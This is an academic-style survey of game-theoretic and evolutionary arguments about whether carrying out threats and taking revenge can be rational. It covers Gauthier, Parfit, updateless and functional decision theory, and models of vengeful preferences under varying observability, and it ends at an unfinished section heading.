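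In the other story, the two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and the neighbour proposes to stop contributing. The farmer threatens to let the lane fall apart if the neighbour stops, but he stops anyway. If the farmer carries out his threat, he will have no usable lane. Had he never made it, he would be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers. Gauthier's new test was whether acting on a commitment leaves the agent better off than never having made it. Keeping the assurance passes this test, but carrying out the threat does not. Gauthier also held that rational agents cannot sincerely intend what they expect to have no reason to do, so a rational farmer could not sincerely make the threat.

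The test still allows commitments that look foolish when the time comes to keep them. Gauthier applied it to a puzzle of Kavka's in which a rich man will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. By morning you have either been paid or not, so drinking would only make you ill for a day. Kavka thought drinking would be irrational, but Gauthier thought you should drink, because a day's illness with a million dollars is better than no illness and no money. When a threat fails, the threatener gets no such compensation, and he learns that making the threat was not to his advantage after all.

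Gauthier noticed that his test would rule out some useful assurances too. Suppose helping a neighbour in return for his help has an 80% chance of leaving you with 8 and a 20% chance of leaving you with 0, while doing without his help gives you 5. The expected payoff is 6.4, so an assurance is worth giving. But if you are unlucky, keeping it leaves you worse off than if you had never given it, so by the test you would not keep it. You could then promise to help only if things turned out well, which in Gauthier's example is not enough to persuade the neighbour.

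Gauthier's solution was to apply the test to whole policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. If the policy has prevented nine price cuts, each of which would have cost the firm 10, and retaliating against a tenth costs 30, the firm is still 60 better off than if it had never had the policy, so retaliating is rational by this test. If retaliating cost 200, it would not be rational, because the policy has saved the firm only 90. Gauthier called a threat apocalyptic when carrying it out would bring disaster on the threatener, and concluded that no rational agent could sincerely make one. Massive nuclear retaliation, which he had defended ten years earlier, seems to be the clearest example.

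Parfit's objection about the rescue party also applies to the firm. The firm will keep the 90 it has gained whether or not it retaliates, so if it expects no further benefit, retaliating only adds a loss of 30. The policy may well have been worth adopting but, as Lewis would say, that does not show that it is rational to carry out.

Gauthier allowed that threats might be entirely irrational in a world of fully rational people, because the rational response to someone with a policy of threatening may be a policy of resisting threats. That policy resembles the one followed by Parfit's threat-ignorer, although Gauthier and Parfit were on opposite sides of the argument.

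### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* argues that Vorobej's objection applies to Gauthier's 1994 theory as much as to the earlier one. An agent that forms an intention to serve certain desires, and keeps those desires, will see that dropping the intention serves them better once the other side has acted. Others can foresee this, so neither the threat nor the assurance will move them. MacIntosh concludes that the agent has to change the desires themselves to make the threat or assurance credible.

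In the nuclear example, the country at first wants to keep its losses as small as possible. MacIntosh proposes that, before making its threat, it adopts a new preference: to keep its losses small unless the rival attacks despite the threat, and in that case to retaliate. Adopting the new preference serves the old one because it cuts the expected loss from 50 to 8. If the attack comes, retaliating serves the new preference. The country has no reason to go back to the old preference, because doing so would stop it from getting what it now wants most. It always does what best serves the desires it has at the time, as the ordinary theory of rational choice requires.

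MacIntosh compares acquiring a disposition to retaliate with strapping oneself into a device that will force one's finger onto the retaliation button after an attack. Few would deny that putting on such a device could be rational, even though retaliating would later be a bad choice. A change of desire locks in the behaviour in the same way, and the agent then acts voluntarily.

This is in effect a choice of v, like Self's decision to take the drug. The argument therefore returns from cool intentions to a real taste for retaliation. This taste is narrower than that of Friedman and Singh's avenger, who punishes any betrayal. MacIntosh's agent wants to carry out threats only against targets that its commitment had some chance of influencing, so it has no wish to retaliate if it discovers that the attacker could never have been deterred.

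MacIntosh goes further, claiming that a fully rational agent would need no drug or hypnotist to change its desires. They would change by themselves whenever that served the old ones, just as its beliefs change with the evidence. The comparison is weak because evidence bears on whether a belief is true, while the usefulness of a desire does not bear on whether its object is worth wanting. Parfit pressed a similar point against Gauthier. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, they would benefit from the belief, but it would still be false. MacIntosh can answer that, on the view Gauthier shares with Hume, desires are neither true nor false, so the agent makes no mistake in changing them. People who think some things are worth wanting regardless of what one wants will not accept this, and MacIntosh argues at length that their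 view leads to contradictions.

The contradiction MacIntosh describes arises when an agent could give itself a useful but irrational intention, for example by arranging to be brainwashed. A theory that recommends whatever serves the agent's aims will recommend the brainwashing. But if the theory also forbids the resulting intention, MacIntosh says, it must forbid the brainwashing too. Parfit avoids the contradiction because he thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational. He can therefore approve of the brainwashing and still call the later retaliation irrational.

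MacIntosh and Kavka disagree partly about which desires count. By the country's original standard, retaliating raises its loss from 100 to 160, and its new preferences do not change those figures. MacIntosh holds that once an agent has lost its old standard, that standard has no authority over what the agent should do. Kavka would describe the same change as a good agent corrupting itself.

### Retaliation as a policy

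Two more recent theories make retaliation rational without changing the agent's desires. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory in 2017. An agent that follows updateless decision theory works out which policy, covering every situation it might face, has the best expected result, judged by what it believed before it learned anything. It follows that policy even after finding out which situation it is in. An agent that follows functional decision theory treats its decision as the output of a procedure that others may have modelled to predict it. When it decides whether to retaliate, it therefore assumes it is also determining what a good predictor would have expected it to do.

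Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate functional decision theory with a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and her victim a million dollars if it came out. She demands $1,000, but only from people she predicts will pay, so someone who would refuse never receives the demand. Under the theory, a person who does receive it should therefore refuse to pay. Someone who follows the theory behaves like Parfit's threat-ignorer without any special liking for defiance.

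The same reasoning favours retaliation in the nuclear example. A policy of retaliating has an expected loss of 8, compared with 50 for a policy of not retaliating, so an updateless agent retaliates after an attack, although it takes no pleasure in doing so and knows that it will lose another 60. Vorobej's objection does not change its decision. If the agent were going to reconsider after an attack, a well-informed rival would have expected that, so reconsidering is part of the worse policy.

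Lewis and Parfit could still reply that the attack has happened and that retaliating prevents nothing. Both sides can accept the figures but disagree about whether an agent that knows it is in the unlucky 5% of cases should keep giving weight to the other 95%. Gauthier came to think that it should not if it would lose more by retaliating than the policy has gained. Updateless decision theory sets no such limit, so its followers could make apocalyptic threats and carry them out. If the agent has misjudged the odds, and its threat lowers the chance of an attack only to 40%, its expected loss is 64, which is worse than doing nothing.

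A policy of retaliating can leave Self better off than a taste for vengeance. In the trust game, a policy of inflicting just over 1 in harm is enough to deter Other. With accidental defections at 5%, as before, a Self with this policy averages almost 0.875 per meeting. That is slightly more than an avenger with v at 0.75 gets, and far more than one with v at 5, which inflicts ten times as much harm as it needs to. The policy can also exempt accidents, provided Self can recognise them and the exemption does not tempt Other to disguise its defections. If Other cannot find out Self's policy, retaliating deters nobody, so the policy-follower lets the defection go, while the avenger still punishes it.

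What an updateless agent would do about Parfit's coconut depends on the same questions. If the threat really came from a moment's forgetfulness, a policy of refusing would not prevent such threats, and the agent would do better to hand over the coconut. But if forgetful people got coconuts, a threat-fulfiller would have a reason to make himself forgetful. Gauthier assumed that any exception of this kind would make the disposition less valuable, and if he was right, the updateless agent refuses and dies.

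Neither theory makes clear who should give way when both sides reason like this. One side can adopt a policy of carrying out its threats while the other adopts a policy of ignoring them, each expecting the other to adjust. Each side then has a reason to commit first.

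## How selection can favour a taste that is costly to act on

A taste for revenge can also become common without anyone choosing it, if people who have it leave more children or attract more imitators than people who lack it. Because selection depends only on material payoffs, the taste can spread only if people gain more from having it than they lose by acting on it, or if acting on it harms others more than it harms the avenger.

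Economists study such tastes with the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, agents act rationally on their preferences while selection acts on the preferences through material payoffs. In their survey, Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace its influence on formal modelling to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. The models repeat four steps:

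1. Each agent inherits preferences, which may differ from its material payoff.
2. Agents meet, and each does what best serves its preferences, given what it knows about the others.
3. Their actions determine their material payoffs.
4. Types that earned more make up a larger share of the next generation, and the process starts again.

In ordinary evolutionary game theory, each agent has a fixed strategy and selection acts on those strategies. In the indirect evolutionary approach, agents adjust their behaviour to the agents they interact with, so one agent's preferences can change how the others treat it.

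To check whether a preference can last, Alger and Weibull imagine a population in which nearly everyone has it and a few mutants have a different one. They call the common preference stable if, whenever the mutants are rare enough, its holders earn strictly more than the mutants in every equilibrium. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) applies this approach to people choosing between AI agents that can only cooperate and agents that can also defect.

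### When proposers recognise a vengeful responder

Güth and Yaari used the approach to explain why people turn down unfair offers. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) uses a simplified version in which the sum is 2. The proposer can split it evenly, or keep 2 − ε and offer the responder ε, the smallest unit of the sum.

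The population has two types. Self-interested responders accept either offer, since ε is better than nothing. Vengeful responders get extra utility from rejecting an unfair offer, more than ε but less than 1, so they reject it. The taste affects only their responses, and as proposers they are as greedy as anyone else.

Güth and Yaari assumed that proposers recognise the responder's type. If ε is 0.1, a proposer offers 1 to a vengeful responder and 0.1 to a self-interested one. The vengeful responder gains 0.9 more in each such meeting and never has to reject an offer, so vengeful types spread. The visible avenger in the trust game gains in the same way. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) extended the argument to agents who answer harm with harm after it is too late to prevent the damage.

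Huck and Oechssler doubted that proposers could usually tell which responders were vengeful, since every responder would like to appear so. They therefore asked whether a taste for revenge could spread if nobody recognised it.

### Anonymous encounters in a small population

In their model, each member of a population of size N meets every other member twice, once as proposer and once as responder. Members know how many vengeful types there are but not who they are, so a proposer must make the same offer to everyone. While vengeful types are few, the greedy offer earns more on average, so everyone makes it. A vengeful responder rejects it every time and gets nothing.

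It looks as if the vengeful must lose. But suppose that ε is 0.1 and that two members are vengeful. Their payoffs depend on the size of the population:

| Population and type | Total as proposer | Total as responder | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 11, vengeful | 9 × 1.9 = 17.1 | 0 | 0.855 |
| N = 11, self-interested | 8 × 1.9 = 15.2 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 0.81 |
| N = 31, vengeful | 29 × 1.9 = 55.1 | 0 | 0.918 |
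| N = 31, self-interested | 28 × 1.9 = 53.2 | 30 × 0.1 = 3 | 0.937 |

Vengeful members earn more than self-interested ones in the smaller population because nobody proposes to themselves. A self-interested proposer meets both vengeful members, while a vengeful proposer meets only the other one and so has one more offer accepted, worth 1.9. As responders, vengeful members give up ε = 0.1 in each of their N − 1 meetings, a total of 1 when N is 11 and 3 when N is 31. The gain equals the loss when N is 20. In general, vengeful types spread if N is smaller than 2/ε.

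Rejecting an offer reduces the responder's payoff by 0.1 and the proposer's by 1.9. In the population of 11, a vengeful member loses 1 in total from its rejections, and each of the other ten loses 1.9. Selection depends on how the types' payoffs compare, so it favours an agent that loses less than its rivals do. In a larger population, the vengeful member loses more because it rejects more offers, but each rival still proposes to it only once and so still loses only 1.9.

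At this stage the taste for vengeance deters nobody and lowers everyone's payoff, including that of the vengeful members. In a population of 11 with no vengeful members, everyone averages 1. With one, the vengeful member averages 0.95 and the rest average 0.905. With two, these averages fall to 0.855 and 0.81, as shown in the table. Selection still favours the vengeful members because the others have lost more.

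Deterrence begins once enough members are vengeful. With five vengeful members out of 11, a self-interested proposer faces five people who would reject a greedy offer and five who would accept it. The greedy offer would earn 0.95 on average and an even split earns 1, so the proposer offers the even split. A vengeful proposer faces only four who would reject, so the greedy offer earns 1.14 on average and the proposer keeps making it. The vengeful members now average 0.87 and the others 0.775. When a sixth member becomes vengeful, everyone offers an even split, nobody rejects anything, and all average 1 again, so selection stops and both types remain.

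In a population of 2/ε or more, the outcome depends on how common vengeful types are at the start. If they are already a majority, proposers make fair offers and nothing selects against the taste. If they are rare, they die out. Huck and Oechssler point out that vengeful types can spread in a population of any size if ε is small enough, but this explains the refusal of tiny offers better than the refusal of substantial ones. They cite experiments in which responders rejected more than half of all offers below a quarter of the pie. An offer of a quarter corresponds to an ε of 0.5, and vengeful types would then spread only in a population of three or fewer.

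### Groups within a larger population

People seldom deal with everyone in their population, so Huck and Oechssler also divide the population into groups. Groups grow when their members do well and split when they reach a maximum size. Occasionally a member changes type or moves to another group. If the maximum group size is below 2/ε and these changes are rare enough, the population makes fair offers almost all the time, whatever its total size. One new vengeful member can start moving a self-interested group toward fair offers, but moving a group back takes at least two changes.

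The proof relies on proposers adjusting their offers as soon as the make-up of their group changes. When Huck and Oechssler give agents fixed strategies instead, the result reverses. Suppose everyone offers an even split and rejects anything less. An agent who would accept any offer can join and do as well as the others, because nobody makes greedy offers. Once there are enough such agents, a newcomer who makes greedy offers does better than everyone else, and the population ends up greedy. Returning to even splits requires both an agent who rejects greedy offers and one who makes fair offers.

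The theorem about groups also doesn't establish how quickly the change happens. It may take a long time, because a group with one or two vengeful members earns less than an entirely self-interested group, where everyone averages 1.

*Carrot or Stick?* (Herold 2003) models groups repeatedly drawn at random from a large population and reshuffled after their members interact. Half of each group's members move first and can cooperate or defect, and the other half respond and can punish a defection. Members do not recognise each other's types, but they know how many responders in their group are punishers. First movers pursue their own material payoff.

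In Herold's numerical example, a group has 20 responders. A first mover gains 1 by defecting but loses 2 if punished, so it cooperates only if it has more than an even chance of meeting a punisher, which requires at least 11 punishers in the group. A responder gains 5 if the first mover cooperates and loses 1 by punishing.

A responder gains from its taste for punishing only if exactly 10 of the other 19 responders are punishers. Its own taste then brings the total to 11, the first movers cooperate, and it is 5 better off. If fewer than 10 of the others are punishers, the first movers defect anyway and it loses 1 each time it punishes. If more than 10 are, the first movers cooperate whether or not it is a punisher.

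When punishers are rare in the population, almost every punisher is in a group with too few others, so it loses by punishing and gains nothing in return. When they are common, most groups have plenty of punishers and nobody has to punish. In the few groups that fall short, one more punisher would often have been enough. This creates a tipping point, at a share of about 44% in the example. Below it the punishers die out, and above it they take over the population. Herold calls the two outcomes a "culture of laissez faire" and a "culture of punishment".

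Responders with a taste for rewarding cooperation give up the most when most first movers cooperate, whereas punishers then give up almost nothing. Rewarders can therefore spread into a self-interested population, but self-interested responders also benefit from the cooperation that rewarders bring about, so neither type drives out the other. With the same payoff figures, rewarders settle at about 59% of responders.

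In Herold's model, rewarders may help punishers past their tipping point. Rewarders make cooperation more common, so punishers have to punish less often and can spread where they would otherwise have died out. The punishers then tend to displace the rewarders, who still have to reward every act of cooperation, and the population comes to enforce cooperation by threat.

Punishers can succeed without benefiting the population. A first mover who faces likely punishment will cooperate even if doing so lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the responder's by only 0.5. If first movers sometimes defect by mistake, punishers occasionally have to act on their taste, and a small share of self-interested responders survives among them.

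### Visible departures from self-interest

In each of these models, agents inherit one particular taste. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved a more general result. In almost every game of a broad class, and for almost every family of departures from material self-interest, some degree of the departure benefits an agent whose preferences others can see. Selection that favours higher material payoffs therefore does not lead the population to pure self-interest.

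Suppose that two firms compete, that the price of their product is 12 minus their combined output, and that production costs nothing. If both firms care only about profit, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose that one firm is spiteful and counts each unit of its rival's profit as a loss of 0.2. It produces 4.5. If the rival still produced 4, the spiteful firm would earn 15.75, which is 0.25 less than before. But the rival knows that the firm is spiteful and cuts its own output to 3.75. The price is then 3.75, and the spiteful firm earns 16.875.

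Heifetz and colleagues call the loss of 0.25 the direct effect of the disposition, and the gain from the rival's reaction, here 1.125, the indirect effect. If the firm is half as spiteful, the direct loss falls by roughly three quarters, to about 0.07, but the indirect gain falls only by about half, to 0.55. As spite shrinks further, the direct loss becomes negligible compared with the gain, because payoffs are nearly flat around their maximum, whereas the other side's reaction generally shrinks only in proportion to the spite. The theorem also implies that a player can usually gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from its own, which extends Schelling's point about agents who are rewarded for carrying out threats.

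The theorem does not establish which departures are beneficial. Depending on the game, a little altruism may help and a little spite may hurt, or the other way round. The theorem also assumes that players can vary their actions by small amounts. In the trust game, Other has only two options, so v helps Self only if it is above the threshold, and a v of 0.25 has no effect.

In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) also studied where such a population ends up. They imagine a game in which each player picks a type and receives the material payoff that type would earn. If repeatedly discarding types that always do worse than some alternative leaves only one type, the population converges on that type from any starting mixture that includes every type.

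### Substitutes and complements

Whether selection favours spite or altruism depends largely on how one player's best action responds to the other's. Actions are strategic substitutes if doing more gives the other player a reason to do less, as when the rival firm cut its output because the spiteful firm produced more. They are strategic complements if doing more gives the other player a reason to do more, as when two partners in a venture make each other's work more productive.

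Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the answer to their question turns on this distinction. To see how, suppose that each partner in the venture earns its own effort multiplied by 6, minus its own effort, plus half the other's effort, so that with efforts x and y a partner gets x × (6 − x + y/2). Two self-interested partners each put in 4 and earn 16, the same as the two self-interested firms. Now let selection act on the weight that each player gives to the other's payoff, with everyone's weight visible:

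| | Competing firms (substitutes) | Partners (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each when all are self-interested | 16 | 16 |
| Weight on the other's payoff that selection settles on | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| Payoff to each when all have that weight | 13.5 | 16.875 |
| Payoff to a self-interested newcomer | 12.96 | 16.74 |

A spiteful firm gains because its rival backs off, and an altruistic partner gains because the other partner works harder in response. Once everyone gives the other player's payoff the weight that selection favours, a self-interested newcomer earns less than the rest in both games. The partners are then better off than they were under self-interest, but the firms are worse off, and none of them can profitably stop being spiteful.

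Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, extended the analysis from altruism to spite. Possajennikov found that spite is stable for a large set of parameters, but only when players can see each other's preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises this work differently, saying that altruism is stable where players' actions benefit each other and spite is stable where they harm each other. The two descriptions agree in the games above, because more output by one firm both harms its rival and makes the rival produce less.

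A contribution to a common good always benefits the others, but they may respond by contributing less. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, found that selection favours malevolence when contributions are substitutes in this way. A malevolent member contributes less, the others make up part of the difference, and the effort it saves is worth more than the public good it loses. When contributions are complements, benevolence spreads because the others respond to a larger contribution by contributing more. Heifetz and colleagues' general formula for the direction of selection gives the same result. Whether actions help or harm the other player enters the formula twice and cancels out, so the direction depends only on whether actions are substitutes or complements.

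Cheikbossian and Peña simulated populations in which people contribute in pairs. The average weight on the partner's payoff settled near 0.17 when efforts were strongly complementary and near −0.25 when they were less so. When efforts were close to interchangeable, it fell towards −0.67, and the population then split into groups with distinct preferences. Preferences were closer to self-interest in larger groups, because one person's bias has less influence on what everybody else does. In one setting, the average weight approached about −0.52 in pairs before the population split, but settled at about −0.20 in groups of four, without a split.

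Unlike an avenger, a spiteful firm overproduces against every rival, including one that has never harmed it. The games with substitutes therefore show how selection can favour a wish to see others lose, but not that this wish will be limited to those who deserve it.

### One taste for many games

Most of these models let a taste evolve in a single game, which may overstate how well it would do in a more varied environment. Güth and Napel (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, compare a taste that succeeds this way to a rare virus that takes over a monoculture but would have no chance in a natural ecosystem. They studied people who dislike unequal outcomes and who sometimes play the ultimatum game and sometimes the dictator game, in which the proposer simply divides the money and the responder has no say.

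In Güth and Napel's model, someone whose dislike of inequality has a strength of 0.6 turns down any offer below about 34% of the pie in the ultimatum game, so a self-interested proposer who can see this taste has to offer that much. In the dictator game, one version of the model has the same person give away half the pie as dictator and get nothing from a self-interested dictator. Averaged over the two roles, this person gets a quarter of the pie and the self-interested player gets three quarters. The taste raises earnings in the ultimatum game but lowers them in the dictator game, so selection on the two games together can favour it or work against it. Güth and Napel found that the result depends on the exact form of people's dislike of inequality and on whether they can have different attitudes in different kinds of game.

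A vengeful agent faces a similar problem when retaliation can deter in some situations but not in others. An agent that could tell them apart would do best to want revenge only where others might have foreseen its anger. But Huck and Oechssler expected people who have acquired a preference for punishing to act on it even where it does them no good.

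## What changes when others can see the disposition fully, partly or not at all

Most of the avengers who did well in these models had dispositions that others could see. Huck and Oechssler's avengers were anonymous, and when rare they could spread only in a small population or a small group. People usually know each other's tempers only partly, so the value of a taste for revenge may depend on observability, the chance that one agent perceives another's preferences before acting.

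The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modelled full, partial and no visibility of preferences in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, members of a large population are paired at random to play a game in which both players have the same options and payoffs. Each player sees the other's preferences with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about them. In most earlier models, selection adjusted the strength of one particular taste, such as altruism. Dekel and colleagues allowed every possible preference over the outcomes of the game. They called a population stable, roughly, if no small group of newcomers with other preferences could earn more than the residents.

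### Preferences that nobody can see

If others cannot see dispositions at all (p = 0), only Nash equilibria of the material game can be stable. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and someone who defects on a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose everyone in the population likes cooperating and does so. A selfish newcomer looks like everyone else, so others cooperate with it. It earns 4 in almost every match, and its type spreads. The same thing happens whenever a taste leads people to do something other than what would earn them the most, given how others behave, because a selfish newcomer faces the same behaviour as the residents and responds to it better.

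Dekel and colleagues also found that when preferences are invisible, every strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who deviates alone does worse) is stable, even if everyone would be better off in a different equilibrium.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion for populations that split into subgroups to interact. When nobody can see anyone else's preferences, self-interest resists small invasions in essentially any standard environment, and in a large set of environments it is stable wherever the population starts. The result requires many subgroups, which fits what Huck and Oechssler found in small populations. When preferences are visible, self-interest can be unstable, and the working-paper version adds that it may be unstable from every starting point if the subgroups are large enough.

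Invisible vengeance lasts longer in the trust game than invisible kindness does in the prisoner's dilemma. Other only needs to know that enough Selves are vengeful, not which ones. If an avenger would inflict harm of 4, for example, Other cooperates with everybody as long as avengers make up more than a quarter of the Selves it meets. But unvengeful Selves then get the same cooperation. If nobody ever defects, the two types earn the same, and only chance changes their shares. If people sometimes defect by accident, the avengers lose more each time, and their share falls until Other has no reason to cooperate.

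All of this assumes that people come to hold correct beliefs about how others behave. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, dropped this assumption and found that a preference others cannot see can then succeed. In Gamba's example, two players take turns to stop or continue. If the first player stops at once, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. If the first continues and the second stops, they get 0 and 2. If both continue, the first player either takes 3 and leaves the other 1, or takes 2 and leaves the other 4. Altruists, who want the largest total, continue every time and finish with 2 and 4. Selfish players expect others to stop or take the 3, so they stop as soon as they can and never find out that they are wrong about the altruists.

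If people play each role half the time and a share q of them are altruists, an altruist averages 3q and a selfish player 0.5 + q, so altruists earn more once they are over a quarter of the population. A mistaken belief could similarly support deterrence, because Others who wrongly think that most Selves would retaliate will cooperate and so never discover the truth. But this does not help the taste for revenge to spread, since unvengeful Selves profit from the mistake as much as avengers do. Accidental defections would also eventually expose the mistake.

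### The secret handshake

If p is 1, meaning everyone sees everyone's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. Dekel and colleagues call a strategy efficient if no other strategy would give the players more when both used it. Their proof imagines newcomers who recognise one another. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, trace this argument, known as the secret handshake, to a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson.

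Suppose two people can each work alone or commit to a joint project. If both work alone, each earns 1, and if both commit, each earns 3. If only one commits, that person gets 0 and the other gets 2.5. Everyone in the population works alone, which is an equilibrium because anyone who committed alone would get 0. Now a few people arrive who are indifferent between all the outcomes, so any action is acceptable to them. They work alone when paired with members of the original population, who have no reason to treat them differently, but commit to the joint project when paired with each other.

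The newcomers earn 1 against residents, as the residents do, but 3 against each other. If they are 1% of the population, they average 1.02 and the residents average 1. Their share of the population grows, and their advantage grows with it. Newcomers can invade any population with an inefficient outcome this way, because they can always copy the residents in mixed pairs and do better among themselves. They can't invade an efficient population this way, since they have no better outcome to switch to.

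This result conflicts with the finding that selection favours spite between competing firms. Newcomers could match the spiteful firms' output when competing with them, and so earn the same 13.5, but produce only 3 each when competing with each other and earn 18, so they would take over. The earlier finding depended on limiting selection to preferences that differ only in the weight a firm puts on its rival's profit, which excludes the preferences newcomers need for the handshake.

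Dekel and colleagues concluded that when others can fully see a disposition, selection favours efficiency and has no general tendency towards either altruism or spite. A taste for revenge therefore has an advantage only if it helps bring about or protect an efficient outcome, not simply because others can see it.

Dekel and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be stable when everyone sees everyone's preferences, but only among people who defect unless they are certain the other will cooperate. A resident who strictly prefers to cooperate with a cooperator would still cooperate with someone who had a 1% chance of defecting. A newcomer could therefore defect 1% of the time without losing anyone's cooperation, and earn 3.01 on average instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. More forgiving residents can lose even more. The resident who survives is indifferent between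 cooperating and defecting when the other is sure to cooperate, and strictly prefers to defect if there is any doubt.

This person behaves like an extremely touchy punisher. It is unclear whether the type is vengeful, because the model specifies only which action a person prefers in each situation, not whether the person wants the other to suffer. Defecting also does not harm this person materially, as revenge harms Self in the trust game, because defecting always gives the higher payoff in a prisoner's dilemma.

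Residents' readiness to defect at the slightest doubt protects cooperation at p = 1 but destroys it at any lower p. Suppose that p is 0.99, so that each player has a 1% chance of not seeing the other's preferences, and a few defectors arrive. A resident who cannot see the other's preferences might be facing a defector, and so defects. A resident who sees that the other is also a resident knows that the other may not see this in return and would then defect. That 1% chance is enough to make the first resident defect too. Cooperation disappears throughout the population, however rare the defectors are. Dekel and colleagues found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable at every p below 1.

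### Partial and blurred views

Dekel and colleagues found that the results for invisible preferences mostly hold when p is close to 0, but that in some games an inefficient strict equilibrium may become unstable at any p above 0. In the joint-project example, suppose that p is 0.1 and that a newcomer commits only when it sees that the other is also a newcomer. When two newcomers meet, there is a 1% chance that both commit, an 18% chance that only one does, and an 81% chance that neither does. Newcomers then average about 1.07 against each other, compared with the residents' 1, because a mismatched pair earns 2.5 in total and a pair working alone earns 2. If the payoff for working alone while the other commits were sufficiently lower, newcomers would not have this advantage at the same p.

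Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this fragility comes from the kind of signal that Dekel and colleagues assumed. When p is small, their players seldom observe each other's preferences, but when they do, they observe them perfectly. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, no matter how often players receive it. A rare but clear signal can therefore affect selection more than frequent vague ones. This may be a reason for caution about evidence from human faces and voices, which people encounter constantly but may read badly.

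The efficiency result also depends on what preferences can be about. In Dekel and colleagues' model, people care about which actions both players take, but not about the other player's type. Herold and Kuzmics (2009) allowed preferences to depend on that type and found that, under full visibility, almost any outcome could be stable if it gave each player more than they could guarantee themselves. Residents may then want to punish newcomers merely for being different. The newcomers still do well with each other, but nearly everyone they meet is a resident, so recognizing each other no longer gives them an overall advantage. Visible hostility to outsiders can therefore stabilize inefficient outcomes as well as efficient ones.

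### Mistakes make excess vengeance expensive

Dekel and colleagues' model has no separate punishment stage, and its players always make the move they intend. Friedman and Singh added accidents and imperfect perception to the trust game. Players fail to make their intended move at an error rate e. For example, Other may mean to cooperate but oversleep, and Self may mean to opt out but twist an ankle and have to rely on Other.

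If Other sees v exactly and nobody makes mistakes, Self's payoff is 0 when v is below c and 1 when it is above, as derived earlier. With mistakes, payoffs above the threshold decline as v rises, at a rate of about e. Setting c at 0.5 and e at 0.05 gives these averages:

| Vengefulness v | What Self and Other intend | Self's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self opts out; Other would defect | −0.045 |
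| 0.25 | Self opts out; Other would defect | −0.057 |
| Just over 0.5 | Self trusts; Other cooperates | 0.831 |
| 2 | Self trusts; Other cooperates | 0.760 |
| 5 | Self trusts; Other cooperates | 0.618 |

The best level of vengefulness is the lowest one that deters. Any weaker vengefulness is worse than none, because Self sometimes trusts by accident and, when betrayed, adds to its loss by taking revenge.

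When Other sees Self's vengefulness v only roughly, Other will often mistake a Self just above the threshold c for one just below it, so Self does better with a margin of safety. The sudden jump in payoffs becomes a slope, and Self's payoff has two peaks, one at v = 0 and another somewhat above c, with a low point between them. If selection changes v gradually, people who start below the low point lose their vengefulness, and those who start above it move to the peak above c. Friedman and Singh therefore expect two types to remain, one unvengeful and the other vengeful enough to deter.

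### Two types and an unreliable signal

The next example has a population of only these two types. The vengeful type has v = 2 and so inflicts harm of 4, c is 0.5, and the error rate is 0.05. Before choosing, Other gets a signal about Self's type that is wrong 10% of the time.

Other cooperates if the average harm it expects from a Self that looks like this one is greater than the 1 it would gain by defecting. Its choice therefore depends on the signal and on how common avengers are:

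| Share of avengers | What happens | Avengers earn | Unvengeful Selves earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Avengers trust and the rest opt out; Other cooperates with those who look vengeful | 0.418 | −0.036 |
| 13.6% to 75% | Some unvengeful Selves also trust; Other sometimes cooperates with those who look unvengeful | More than 0.5 | 0 |
| Over 75% | Everyone trusts; Other cooperates whatever the signal | 0.760 | 0.855 |

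In the first row, Other defects against an avenger 14% of the time, either because it misread the avenger or because it defected by accident. The avenger loses 1 from each defection and another 2 by taking revenge, but still comes out well ahead. The unvengeful type opts out, except that one time in twenty it trusts by accident, and Other usually defects.

When avengers are over 75% of the population, even a Self that looks unvengeful is quite likely to be an avenger whom Other has misread. At exactly 75%, avengers make up a quarter of those who look unvengeful (7.5% of all Selves out of 30%). Defecting on such a Self brings an expected harm of 1 (a quarter of 4), which cancels the gain. Above that share, the expected harm exceeds the gain, so Other cooperates whatever the signal. The unvengeful then get the same cooperation as the avengers without the losses that come from taking revenge.

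The share of avengers rises when it is below 75% and falls when it is above. At 75%, Other does equally well whether or not it defects on a Self that looks unvengeful. If it defects on such a Self about 8% of the time, both types earn about 0.73, because Other treats avengers just enough better to offset what they lose by punishing accidents.

If avengers are very rare, however, they may never spread. When fewer than 3.6% of Selves are vengeful, a second outcome is possible, in which every Self opts out and Other would defect on anyone. Below 0.2%, it is the only possible outcome. When this happens, a Self that trusts by accident almost always meets defection, which hurts avengers more than other Selves, so avengers die out.

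### How the level of vengeance responds to sharper perception

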